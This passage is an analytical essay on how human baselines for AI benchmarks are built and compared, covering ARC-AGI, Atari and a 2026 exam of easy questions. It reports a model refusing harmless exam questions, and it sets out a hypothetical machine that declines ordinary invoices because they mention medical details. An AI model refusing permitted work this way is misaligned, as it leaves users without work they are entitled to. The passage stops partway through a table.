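She is above the median on faculty $i$ when $G+E_i>0$, or in other words when $G>-E_i$. She is above the median on all ten when $G$ is greater than every one of $-E_1,\ldots,-E_{10}$. Because the bell curve is symmetric, $-E_i$ has the same distribution as $E_i$. So $G$ is competing with ten other independent draws from its own distribution, and each of the eleven is equally likely to be the largest. The probability that $G$ wins is therefore

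$$P(\text{above all ten medians})=\frac{1}{11}\approx9\%.$$

$G$ is also equally likely to come second, third or last, so the number of faculties on which a person is above the median is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10.

If a machine scores exactly at the median on each of the ten faculties, one person in eleven beats it on all of them, one in eleven beats it on none, and the other nine beat it on some but not all. About 91% of people therefore beat the machine on at least one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, the figure would be 99.9%.

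Burnell and colleagues' statement is true of each faculty separately. A machine just above the median does better than half the sample at memory and better than half at reasoning, but the two halves are not the same people. If the statement means that the machine matches half the sample in every faculty at once, it is false in this model, because the machine does that for only about 9% of people. It would be true if the correlation between every pair of faculties were 1, so that people ranked in the same order in each.

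The machine has to be well above the median to match most people across the board. These are the shares of people whom it equals or beats on all ten faculties:

| The machine's percentile on every faculty | If faculties are unrelated | If every correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.1% | 9% |
| 86th | 22% | 50% |
| 90th | 35% | 60% |
| 99th | 90% | 93% |

To match half the sample in this sense, a machine needs to be at about the 86th percentile on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues also say that a machine at the 99th percentile on every faculty could match almost anyone in the sample, and that claim is much sounder. This higher standard is close to the one Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, used in January 2025 when he spoke of AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" (quoted by Kanchwala).

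Allowing exceptions also lets many more people pass. In the model with correlations of 0.5, 18% of people score above the median on at least nine of the ten faculties, and 45% do on at least six. The share who pass without exceptions falls as tasks are added, because with $k$ tasks only $1/(k+1)$ of people are above the median on all of them. If Legg set his bar at the median score on each of 1,000 tasks, only about one person in 1,000 would pass. He can avoid this by choosing tasks that nearly everyone can do and requiring only a pass, but many people would still fail at least one, for example because they are dyslexic or can't read a map.

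### Should most people be able to pass?

In 2023 Legg complained that some people wanted a bar for AGI "so high that most humans wouldn't pass it", and took this as a sign of how much progress AI had made. Marcus replied that Legg was lowering the basketball rim from ten feet to seven. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, he wrote, but nobody would buy a calculator just because it was better than the average person, or even the best person, since a calculator has to be right every time. In his view an AGI should do what people ask of it, and recognize and decline what it can't do.

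They also disagreed about who had changed the standard for AGI. About 18 months earlier, Marcus had offered Elon Musk a bet on when AGI would arrive. Morris and colleagues list the five tasks he proposed: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into symbolic form. By Marcus's count, ordinary people could do three of these, and the field thought his criteria reasonable. He had defined AGI at the time as flexible and general, with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", and he considered Legg's new wording a retreat.

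In the multiplication example, the machine got 12 products out of 20 right and the average adult got 9. The machine beat the average but would still be useless as a calculator, so Marcus is right about what buyers want. But nobody would say that an adult who got 12 right lacked general intelligence. The standard for a calculator is also stricter than Marcus's own definition, which requires only reliability comparable to a human's.

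A benchmark should measure reliability separately, though, because an average score can hide it. Suppose a clerk and a machine each process 95 invoices out of 100 correctly. The clerk flags ten invoices as doubtful, including the five she gets wrong, and a colleague checks those ten. The machine flags none, so the colleague has to check all 100. The clerk and the machine have the same score and percentile, but the machine creates ten times as much checking.

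Definitions can also exclude most people by accident. An online forum post argued that "anything a human can do" sounds like an ordinary human standard, but almost nobody meets it because it includes whatever Einstein could do. Critics can then call AGI a human-level milestone and say it is far away because machines haven't reached a level that hardly any humans reach. According to the post, any definition of general intelligence should include at least the average person.

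A commenter took the opposite view, that a definition which includes most humans is bad. The commenter argued that everything interesting humanity does is the work of people who can do what most people can't, and that the warnings about AGI over the years were about machines with that kind of ability. The author replied that those warnings were mostly about superintelligence, which already has its own name.

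The commenter has a good point about science, where a few people make most of the important discoveries. The point applies less to the economy as a whole, since most wages pay for work that many people could learn to do. So the bar should depend on the claim. Someone worried that a machine might invent a new kind of weapon should compare it with the best scientists, and someone forecasting unemployment should compare it with typical workers in each job. The typical person seems the right choice for the claim that a machine is generally intelligent in the way people are, because a higher bar would imply that most people are not generally intelligent.

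### One games tester and the world records

Researchers who train machines to play Atari video games have used two very different standards for the same games. The 2015 paper *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues including Legg and Hassabis, presented DQN, a program that learned 49 games from only the screen and the score. The human baseline was one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played it about 20 times, with the sound off and for at most five minutes each time.

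They put every game on a common scale, on which random play scores 0% and the tester 100%:

$$100\times\frac{\text{program's score}-\text{random score}}{\text{tester's score}-\text{random score}}$$

"Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" defined human level in a game as a score at least 75% of the way from random play to one particular person's average. DQN reached that level in 29 of the 49 games.

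The scale has no upper limit, so a few games can dominate an average. In Breakout, where the player knocks down a wall with a ball, the standard reference scores are 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the tester. A program that averages 290 points gets about 1,000%. If it plays nine other games at random, its mean across all ten is still about 100%.

Later programs did far better than the tester. One called Rainbow had a median of about 200% across the games. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, then replaced the tester with the human world record, which they found for 58 games. The records had a median of 4,400% on the old scale. On a new scale, with the record at 100%, Rainbow's median for the same play fell from 200% to about 4%, and it beat the record in only two games.

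Part of this gap could come from playing time, since record holders may play for hours and Rainbow's games stopped after 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues checked this by retraining Rainbow under stricter rules. Removing the time limit raised its median only from 2.6% to 2.8%.

The argument began again in 2020, when DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the tester on all 57 games of a standard set. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) disputed DeepMind's claim that Agent57 was superhuman and called for programs to be compared with world records. In *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023), Fan, Zhuang and colleagues reported both measures for their own program, which averaged 10,077% of the tester's level but beat the world record in only 24 of the 57 games. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), no program had yet averaged 80% of the best human scores.

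Researchers disagree on what to call the tester. Toromanoff and colleagues describe the 2015 scores as a "beginner" baseline, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the scores of professional testers as an "expert" baseline. Both words are defensible because the tester was an expert at playing games in general but, after two hours of practice, still a beginner at most of these.

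World records are a better guide to the limits of human play, but like any maximum they depend on how many people have tried, and a popular game will have attracted far more serious players than an obscure one. A program at 4% of the record may also be better than its score suggests, because in some games points accumulate for as long as the player survives, and a person who plays for ten times as long is not ten times as skilful. Neither baseline shows what share of players a program would beat. That would require testing a sample of players, as ARC Prize has done for its puzzles, where it lowered the standard from the second-best player to the median one.

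The tester's scores are still used as fixed reference values, as in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), which uses them for 26 games. They work for comparing one program with another, as any constant would, but a score of 100% means only that a program has matched one person who had practised for an afternoon.

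## Test people and machines on the same terms

Students who look up the prices of computer parts online find about 0.68 correct prices a minute when they are alone, and 0.87 when somebody is watching. These averages come from Klehe and Anderson's *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007). Suppose a machine finds 0.60 a minute as its customers ordinarily use it, and 0.80 after its makers have spent weeks improving its instructions. There are four ways to compare them:

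| | People alone: 0.68 | People watched: 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine as ordinarily used: 0.60** | People are 13% faster | People are 45% faster |
| **Machine at its best: 0.80** | The machine is 18% faster | People are 9% faster |

People win if both sides perform as usual or if both do their best. The machine wins only if its makers compare its best result with the students' usual performance. A mismatch like this can decide the outcome whenever the gap between usual and best performance is larger than the gap between the people and the machine. It can also favour people, as when a sceptic types one careless question into a chatbot and compares the answer with a well-paid expert's work (the top right cell).

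### How much people hold back

Klehe and Anderson gave 138 students ten minutes to practice a task, then left them alone for most of an hour and a half at a computer with games and internet access. About halfway through, the experimenter came back and watched for five minutes, telling anyone who asked that it was just a check on how they were doing. The students spent about 70% of their time on the task before the visit, 82% during it and 59% afterwards.

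The visit also changed what the scores measured. Students who knew more about hardware and web searching found more prices, and the correlation between knowledge and output was 0.33 before the visit, 0.50 while somebody watched, and 0.25 after. Enjoyment of the task mattered less during the visit. Output under supervision was therefore a better guide to what the students could do, though five minutes of supervision is a mild incentive, and they may have been capable of more.

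The experiment tested ideas from a 1988 study of supermarket cashiers. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli had named three conditions for maximum performance in that study: people know somebody is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the test is short enough for them to keep concentrating. The timed observations of the cashiers were meant to meet these conditions, which an ordinary shift does not.

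Later studies found a somewhat closer relationship than the weak one among the cashiers. Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, pooled them and estimated a correlation of 0.42 between ordinary and best performance at work. If both follow bell curves, someone in the better half at full effort is also in the better half in ordinary work with probability

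$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin(0.42)}{\pi}\approx64\%.$$

So more than a third of the people who are above the median at their best are below it the rest of the time.

A correlation only describes how similarly people rank on the two measures. If everybody worked 30% faster when watched, the correlation would be 1, but a machine's percentile could still fall a lot. The average gap matters more for a human baseline, and there is less evidence about it. Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, quote Sackett's complaint that little research had compared typical and maximum performance properly, using the same kind of measure at the same time. People did better under maximum conditions in two of the three laboratory experiments they cite on the average gap.

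Cascio and Aguinis (2001) point out in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* that hiring tests measure applicants at their best, while supervisors later judge them on months of ordinary work. They think this partly explains why hiring procedures have rarely accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in job performance. A company that buys a machine because of its benchmark score has a similar problem, since the machine's makers probably prepared it more carefully for the benchmark than anyone will for everyday work.

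### Whether paying people raises their scores

Researchers who want people to do their best often pay them for correct answers. In 2011 Angela Duckworth and colleagues pooled 46 samples, with 2,008 people, to estimate how much material rewards raise IQ scores. Bet On It's *What Is IQ* quotes their estimate of 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points. The effect was about four points for people with above-average scores and almost fifteen for those with below-average scores, according to Penn Today's *What role does motivation play in IQ testing?* (2011). If this is right, unpaid baselines underestimate low scorers the most and make the range of human ability look wider than it is.

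There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. Stephen Breuning and W. F. Zella wrote one of the pooled studies, on pupils in special education, and Breuning pleaded guilty in 1988 to fraud in other research. *The Impact of Motivation on IQ* (Warne, 2025) lists retraction notices for both that study and Duckworth's paper.

In three randomised trials with 1,201 adults, published in 2022, Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac offered some participants money for good scores on an intelligence test. The payments had no statistically significant effect in any single trial, and larger payments didn't raise scores more than smaller ones. The estimated effect across all three trials was about 0.17 standard deviations, or 2.5 IQ points. Gignac (2018) had also concluded that payment can make adult volunteers try harder without raising their scores much.

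A machine's rank against people depends on which of the two estimates is right. Suppose a machine scores at the median of an unpaid sample whose scores follow a bell curve. If paying people raises all their scores by 0.64 standard deviations, the machine falls to the 26th percentile, but if it raises them by 0.17, the machine falls only to the 43rd.

Rewards may have larger effects on people who didn't volunteer. Uri Gneezy and colleagues (2019) gave pupils at two American and four Shanghai high schools a 25-minute mathematics test with 25 questions from past PISA assessments. Just before the test, some of the American pupils received an envelope of 25 one-dollar bills and learned that they would lose a dollar for every question they didn't answer correctly. The researchers made an equivalent offer in Shanghai. Because the pupils didn't hear about the money until then, it could affect their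 effort but not their preparation.

The American pupils' scores rose substantially, and Gneezy and colleagues estimated that a similar improvement nationwide would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th in the 2012 PISA mathematics ranking. The Shanghai pupils' scores did not rise substantially, probably because the pupils were already trying hard. If so, part of the usual difference between the two groups is a difference in behaviour, though the test is supposed to measure capability. Romero and colleagues used PISA results to build their scale for the world's population, so that scale may include some of this difference too.

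Bates and Gignac's adults had chosen to take part, and many of them probably wanted to do well anyway, whereas the pupils were simply given a test. A benchmark's author can't know in advance which group her own sample will resemble, but she can easily find out by offering a randomly chosen half of the people a larger reward. If that half does no better than the other, lack of money is probably not holding anybody back.

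### Firestone's argument about machines

Machines can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested, as Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He applies Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to both people and machines. He says that before concluding that one lacks something the other has, researchers should check whether either worked under a restriction the other didn't share. He calls a comparison without such restrictions "species-fair", a term from research on animals.

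His examples come from programs that label images. Researchers had produced abstract patterns that a program would confidently label as a familiar object, such as a baseball. A person would call such a picture an abstract pattern, but the program had to choose from a fixed list of labels that didn't include that one, so the different answers didn't necessarily mean that machines see nothing like people do. Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone made people choose between labels too, and the participants picked the machine's label far more often than chance.

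People are also restricted by their eyes, which see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, whereas a program receives the whole image at the same sharpness. Someone can therefore make tiny changes to a photograph that mislead the program but that people don't notice. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) added a stage to their programs that blurred images roughly as the retina does, then altered photographs to mislead those programs. People who saw the altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second also made more mistakes. They would have had little trouble with more time, so the experiment limited the people through short viewing times as well as the programs through blurring.

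Firestone's argument can be used to excuse any failure. A machine's maker can always say that the machine has the ability and that something superficial got in the way, and a teacher can say the same about a pupil. But in both of these experiments, researchers removed or equalised a specific restriction, and much of the difference went away. A maker who can't name the restriction, or who removes it and still sees the machine fail, has no evidence for the hidden ability. Some restrictions are also part of the product. A driverless car that hits a post because its camera is poor has still failed, even if its software would have recognised the post in a sharper picture.

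Firestone's argument also complicates what "the same terms" means. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and machines the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. This is a sensible default, but identical materials can be much harder for one side. A photograph and a list of its pixel values contain the same information, yet hardly anyone could find the dog in the list. With text, a language model has the advantage because it receives the characters directly, while a person has to make them out on a page. Burnell and colleagues regard the model's task as an easier version of reading, and think an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it. When no single format suits both sides, each should get the one that suits it, and the author should report the differences.

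### One try, three tries or every try

The number of attempts can change a score more than any reward. Suppose a machine answers each question correctly 90% of the time, and its tries are independent. With three tries, the probability that it succeeds at least once is

$$1-0.1^3=99.9\%,$$

and the probability that it succeeds every time is

$$0.9^3\approx73\%.$$

The machine's maker can advertise the first number and its critics the second.

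These calculations depend on the machine's errors being random. A different machine might also average 90%, but always get the same tenth of the questions wrong:

| Standard | Errors at random | Always the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right on one try | 90% | 90% |
| Right at least once in three | 99.9% | 90% |
| Right at least twice in three | 97.2% | 90% |
| Right all three times | 72.9% | 90% |

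A person who gets 95% on one try would beat either machine on equal terms. If her errors are also random, she has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and an 86% chance of succeeding all three times. The machine with random errors beats her only if it gets three tries and she gets one.

The right standard depends on how the answers will be used. Getting at least one of three answers right is valuable if there is a way to identify the correct one, such as a proof checker in mathematics. It helps little if a patient receives three different diagnoses and can't tell which is correct. Taking the majority answer doesn't require a way to check each one. If the machine works unattended and every mistake costs money, it should be judged on whether it is right every time.

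### Easy questions, sixteen times over

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests whether language models are right every time on questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 such questions, each with three variants that require the same skill, for a total of 544.

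Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often it would get a whole family of four questions right on four tries each, or 16 answers without a mistake. If a model got a question right $c$ times out of six, the probability that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct is

$$\binom{c}{4}\bigg/\binom{6}{4}.$$

For five correct answers out of six, this is 5/15, or one third. They multiply the results for the four questions, so one mistake in 24 answers reduces the score for that family from 100% to 33%.

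These are the results for five of the 18 models, each at its highest tested effort setting:

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

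The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right all 16 times. The strongest and weakest models look almost equally good by the most generous standard but are 74 points apart by the strictest. On average, about half of the models' shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Real models therefore fall between the two columns of the earlier table.

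#### How people did on the same questions

People got some of these questions wrong, so the 86% shouldn't be compared with a perfect score. Four people answered each original question, at their own pace, with pen and paper but no calculator, search engine or other help. Their answers to the 136 questions in the final exam were right 90.8% of the time. Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on one try.

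Neither the human score nor the models' scores fairly represent general ability. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of the four people solved it, which raised the human score. People scored 80.3% on the 315 candidate questions before this selection. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, which probably lowered the models' scores, though most of the 18 models came out later. Choosing questions that people had failed and machines had passed would favour the machines.

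People and models also struggled with different things. People were worst at logical deduction, which models nearly always got right. Models' weakest areas included counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people did well. One candidate question was about an event that never happened, and three of the four people named a real treaty in response.

The exam has no human score for consistency, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge, because each person answered a question once and nobody answered the variants. But the single-try score sets some limits. Nobody can get all 16 answers right more often than she gets one of them right. If the variants are as hard as the originals, which was roughly true for the models, people's consistency score could be at most about 91%. If their slips were completely random, it would be about

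$$0.908^{16}\approx21\%.$$

The true figure is probably somewhere in between. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose single-try scores were close to people's, scored 63% and 68% for consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% may therefore be better than the average person's result, although its margin of error is about four points. For most of the other models, nobody can say whether they are more or less consistent than people.

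Consistency would be harder to test in people than in models, because people remember the question. Changing the details helps, since a person who remembers counting one set of mugs still has to count the next. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers later repeated questions that people had got wrong. In one question, Ali is facing Chicago and turns right, and people have to say where Chicago now is in relation to Ali. People's second answers to the repeated questions were moderately consistent with their first, so people, like models, seem to make some errors repeatedly and others only occasionally.

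### The other conditions to match

Attempts and rewards are only two of the conditions that can differ. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) mentions motivation, time limits and interfaces as reasons why separate studies of people on the same kind of puzzle may be hard to compare. If these matter between two groups of people, they are likely to matter at least as much between people and machines. A benchmark's author could match the main conditions like this:

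| Condition | For people | For the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A written page that other people have tried out | The same page, without tuning on the test questions |
| Practice | A few examples with answers | The same examples |
| Time | Enough for nearly everyone to finish | A stated limit on time or cost |
| Attempts | A stated number | The same number |
| Tools | A stated list | The same or the nearest equivalent |
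| Reward | Payment for correct answers | The highest effort setting |

#### Instructions and practice

People who don't understand a task usually ask, so Klehe and Anderson's experimenter stayed in the room during the practice period. A model that receives the same written instructions may have to guess. But a company can try fifty versions of the instructions on its model and publish the best result, which study participants can't do. Bad instructions could lower the scores of either people or models, so it helps to try them out first on people and models that won't take part in the final test.

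Researchers can't match practice exactly, because it is unclear what a machine's training corresponds to in a person. When DQN learned to play Atari games, it had the equivalent of about 38 days of play in each game, while the human tester had two hours. But the tester had also spent a lifetime learning what doors, ladders and keys are for. Researchers can at least match the practice that takes place during the test and report how much earlier practice each side had with similar tasks. To compare how fast people and machines learn, they would also need to control the earlier practice.

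#### Time and effort

Many language models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. On the exam by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 79.3% on one try at low effort and 91.7% at maximum effort. People got 90.8%, so the setting determines whether the model does worse or slightly better than they did. People took a median of about a minute per question, but they had no time limit and weren't told to hurry. For a test of capability, the higher setting seems the fairer comparison.

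More reasoning helps with some tasks more than others. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on pictures. A model that reasons for longer can check its arithmetic, but this may not help much if it has misread the picture.

Speed can also be part of the task. Burnell and colleagues note that a driverless car has to recognise a hazard in time, and that a system that fixes a software bug in a minute is more useful than one that needs six hours. In such cases, the benchmark's designer can score accuracy within a deadline. The designer can also match cost instead of time, for example by allowing $20 of computing for the machine and $20 of wages for the person, but the result will then change whenever prices do.

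#### Tools

A calculator makes a person better at arithmetic, but we don't usually say it makes her more intelligent. Burnell and colleagues see the same difficulty in testing a model together with its harness. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the harness can matter a great deal. They still recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and it may be impossible to separate the model from the rest. We test people as whole systems too, since we can't switch off the other parts of a person's mind to test one alone.

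Some tests should still restrict tools. Letting a system search the internet, for example, would spoil a test of what it remembers about historical events. Burnell and colleagues therefore let the permitted tools vary from test to test, but want people in any human baseline to have the same tools as the machine. In the multiplication example, that means comparing a machine that can run a calculator program with an adult who has her phone. Both will get nearly all the products right, which will show that the test is too easy to distinguish between them.

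Some tools have no exact equivalent. People who took the exam by Kelly and colleagues could write on paper, while the models could produce long passages of hidden reasoning before they answered. These seem close enough to treat as equivalent, since both help keep track of intermediate steps. Letting a model consult a thousand copies of itself would be harder to match, and the fairest human comparison might be a large organisation.

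#### Scoring

Even if people and machines work under the same conditions, the answer key may favour one of them. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that people's answers to questions from nine benchmarks agreed with the official ones only 69.7% of the time on average. Some of these people were presumably wrong, but the paper concludes that some of the official answers were doubtful too. A machine that has learned to give the expected answers can beat people on such a benchmark without being any better at the task.

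Kelly and colleagues had someone check whether the person or the question was at fault for each human mistake. They also audited the 251 question families that had passed the human test and threw out 115 for ambiguous wording, wrong answers or similar faults. Since nearly half of these deliberately simple question families were faulty, the answer keys of more complicated benchmarks deserve at least as much suspicion.

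### What a machine can do and what it tends to do

A test can measure capability or behaviour in machines, just as it can in people. Burnell and colleagues use the word "propensities" for what a system tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks, and distinguish these from its cognitive abilities. A model that can write a correct program may still tend to leave out the tests unless someone asks for them. That tendency affects its users, but a company that wants to know what the model could do after some adjustment will care more about its capability.

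Refusals show the difference between what a model can do and what it does. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its attempts at the exam by Kelly and colleagues, though the questions are harmless. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because a model shouldn't refuse such basic tasks, which gives Opus a consistency score of 63.0%. Counting refusals as correct would raise the score to 67.4%. The lower score is a reasonable measure of how Opus behaves, while the higher one is closer to a measure of capability, though it assumes that Opus would have answered every question it refused correctly.

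Researchers often treat people who refuse a task more leniently than machines that do. Eight of Klehe and Anderson's students gave up because they found the price search too strenuous or too boring, and the published averages exclude them. That is fine in a study of how motivation works, but a benchmark that excluded the people who quit and scored a machine's refusals as zero would be comparing people's capability with the machine's behaviour.

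Suppose a clerk and a machine each receive 100 invoices. The machine declines 20 because they mention medical details, and gets 95% of the rest right. The clerk puts off 10 until after the deadline and gets 90% of the rest right.

| | Clerk | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among those attempted | 90% | 95% |
| Correct among all 100 | 81% | 76% |

The machine does better on the invoices it attempts, but the clerk gets more invoices done overall. Each row scores both by the same rule, so testing them on the same terms doesn't settle which is better. A manager who wants the invoices processed this month needs the second row. If she can get the machine's maker to stop the refusals, the first row is the better guide, but only if the 20 invoices the machine declined are no harder than the rest. To find out, testers would have to remove the medical details from those 20 and give them to the machine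 again, and ask the clerk to finish her remaining 10.

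## A worked example: the human baselines of the ARC-AGI tests

A puzzle in the first ARC-AGI test consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule, such as "every object falls to the bottom", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet, who published the test in 2019, gave each puzzle its own rule to make memorization harder, and left out anything that requires language or specialist knowledge. ARC Prize, which he co-founded, has since released two more tests. It says that people can solve every task in both, but its own data also show that people often fail.

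### Crowd workers on ARC-AGI-1

Only two people originally attempted the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. They scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC-AGI-2*, the technical report on the second test. Their scores show that the puzzles are solvable, but two people are too few to show how people in general would do. To get a better estimate, LeGris, Vong and colleagues tested 1,729 crowd workers on the 800 public puzzles (*H-ARC*, 2024). Most workers got five random puzzles, with three tries at each, and about 10 to 12 people attempted each puzzle. Workers received $10, plus $1 if they solved and adequately described a randomly chosen puzzle.

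| | Training puzzles | Evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on the first try | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average success within two tries | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Average success within three tries | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles that at least one person solved | 98.8% | 98.8% |

About a quarter of the people working on the evaluation puzzles dropped out. Counting every puzzle they skipped as failed would lower the average from 64.2% to 55.9%, and counting them all as solved would raise it to 68.9%.

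LeGris and colleagues say that the averages depend on the pay and on who took part, and regard the 98.8% as closer to human competence. They conclude that human intelligence is in principle capable of solving any of these puzzles. But the 98.8% is a result for groups of about ten people, and a group can do well on puzzles that most of its members fail. If a share $p$ of people can solve a puzzle and ten random people try it, the probability that at least one succeeds is

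$$1-(1-p)^{10},$$

and the probability that at least two succeed is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}-10p(1-p)^9.$$

| Share of people who can solve the puzzle | At least one of ten solves it | At least two of ten solve it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 9% |
| 10% | 65% | 26% |
| 20% | 89% | 62% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% |

A puzzle that four people in five can't solve will therefore count as solvable about nine times out of ten. The 98.8% figure is good evidence that almost every puzzle can be solved by someone. The 64.2% figure is the relevant one for a claim about a typical crowd worker.

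In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, and 88% with far more computing power, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle. Both scores are higher than the crowd workers' average on the evaluation puzzles and lower than the two original testers' scores. The comparison is rough, because o3 and the two groups of people worked on different sets of puzzles.

### Two solvers on ARC-AGI-2

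For its second test, ARC Prize brought 407 people to a conference room and paid them $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each correct puzzle. A puzzle passed this stage only if at least two people solved it within two tries. If a puzzle had several parts, solving at least one of them within two tries counted as solving it. ARC Prize then reported that people had solved 100% of the puzzles.

The ARC Prize leaderboard listed people at 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2, although the second test's puzzles are harder. The figures aren't comparable, because the 98% is one person's score and the 100% is the share of puzzles that at least two people solved. Participants in the second test tried about 33 grids each on average, so hardly anyone can have attempted all 120 puzzles that ARC Prize uses to score commercial models.

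The average success rate also depends on which puzzles are included. People solved 62% of the grids they attempted during testing, but many of those grids came from puzzles that ARC Prize later dropped. The average for the puzzles it kept was 75% per puzzle, but these seem to include many easy ones meant for training. An online forum post used a chart in the technical report to estimate the average for the 120 scoring puzzles. On average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it, a success rate of 53% or lower.

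By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. This is far better than the average participant's result, and possibly better than anyone would do on all 120 puzzles, although it looks slightly worse than human next to the leaderboard's human score of 100%.

### The players of ARC-AGI-3

The tasks in ARC-AGI-3 are small turn-based video games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get a few keys or a pointer but no instructions, so they have to discover both the goal and the rules. Of the 135 games, ARC Prize has published 25, uses 55 to score commercial models, and keeps 55 for its competition.

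*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ARC Prize tested candidate games on 486 people. ARC Prize's blog post *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458, and neither source explains the difference. The participants were members of the public with varied jobs, incomes, ages and education, and ARC Prize did not select them for ability. They came to a testing centre in San Francisco on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. The reference population is therefore people who could get to San Francisco on a weekday and were willing to play unfamiliar games for about $130.

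Each session lasted 90 minutes, and participants received a fixed $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game they finished. They saw each game only once, and could restart the current level but not return to earlier ones. After 20 minutes on a game, the staff asked them to wrap up, and after 30 they had to stop. Because everyone was new to the game, the results measure how people learn it rather than how well they play after practice.

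ARC Prize thought that a few participants who rushed through the games and abandoned the hard ones had misunderstood the incentive, and it excluded their sessions. But they may have been responding sensibly to the incentive. A game that takes eight minutes and that a player has an 80% chance of finishing pays 50 cents a minute on average, while one that takes 20 minutes with a 40% chance pays 10 cents. ARC Prize also counted an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 actions, so people who gave up almost immediately don't appear in the results. Both rules make sense for measuring capability, but they probably raise the human success rate.

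### Games that at least two people finished

ARC Prize included a game only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished every level. It revised or dropped the rest. The claim that ARC-AGI-3 is "100% solvable by humans" is therefore true by design, and doesn't reveal how often people succeed. The results for the public games do. These are five of the 25, with the total:

| Game | Plays | Finished | Success rate |
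|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| **All 25 games** | **342** | **145** | **42%** |

So 58% of the attempts failed. One game, lp85, had far more players than the others, but giving every game equal weight raises the average success rate only to 45%. Only six of the 25 games were finished by more than half of their players. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the private games are significantly harder for both people and machines, so success rates on those are probably even lower.

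Very few people could finish all 25 games in the public set at their first attempt. Only 2 of 14 players finished one of those games, bp35. If those 14 are typical, at most about one person in seven could finish the whole set, and the real share is probably much smaller, because different people fail at different games.

### Counting actions

Finishing a game isn't enough for a full score on ARC-AGI-3, because the test also measures how many actions a player needs. If a machine completes a level in $a$ actions and the human baseline is $h$, its score for the level is

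$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count more, and unfinished levels score zero. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a machine that finishes only the first four can get at most 10/15, or 67%. The paper's equation applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132% for a level, but its text and the ARC Prize documentation both give the maximum as 115%.

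At first $h$ was the number of actions taken by the second-best person on each level. In April 2026 ARC Prize replaced this with the median, partly because luck could affect results. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the best possible result impossible to reach.

Suppose ten people play a level and five complete it, in 20, 24, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The old baseline is 24 and the new one is 30. A machine would score as follows:

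| Machine's actions | Score with the old baseline | Score with the new baseline | People who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
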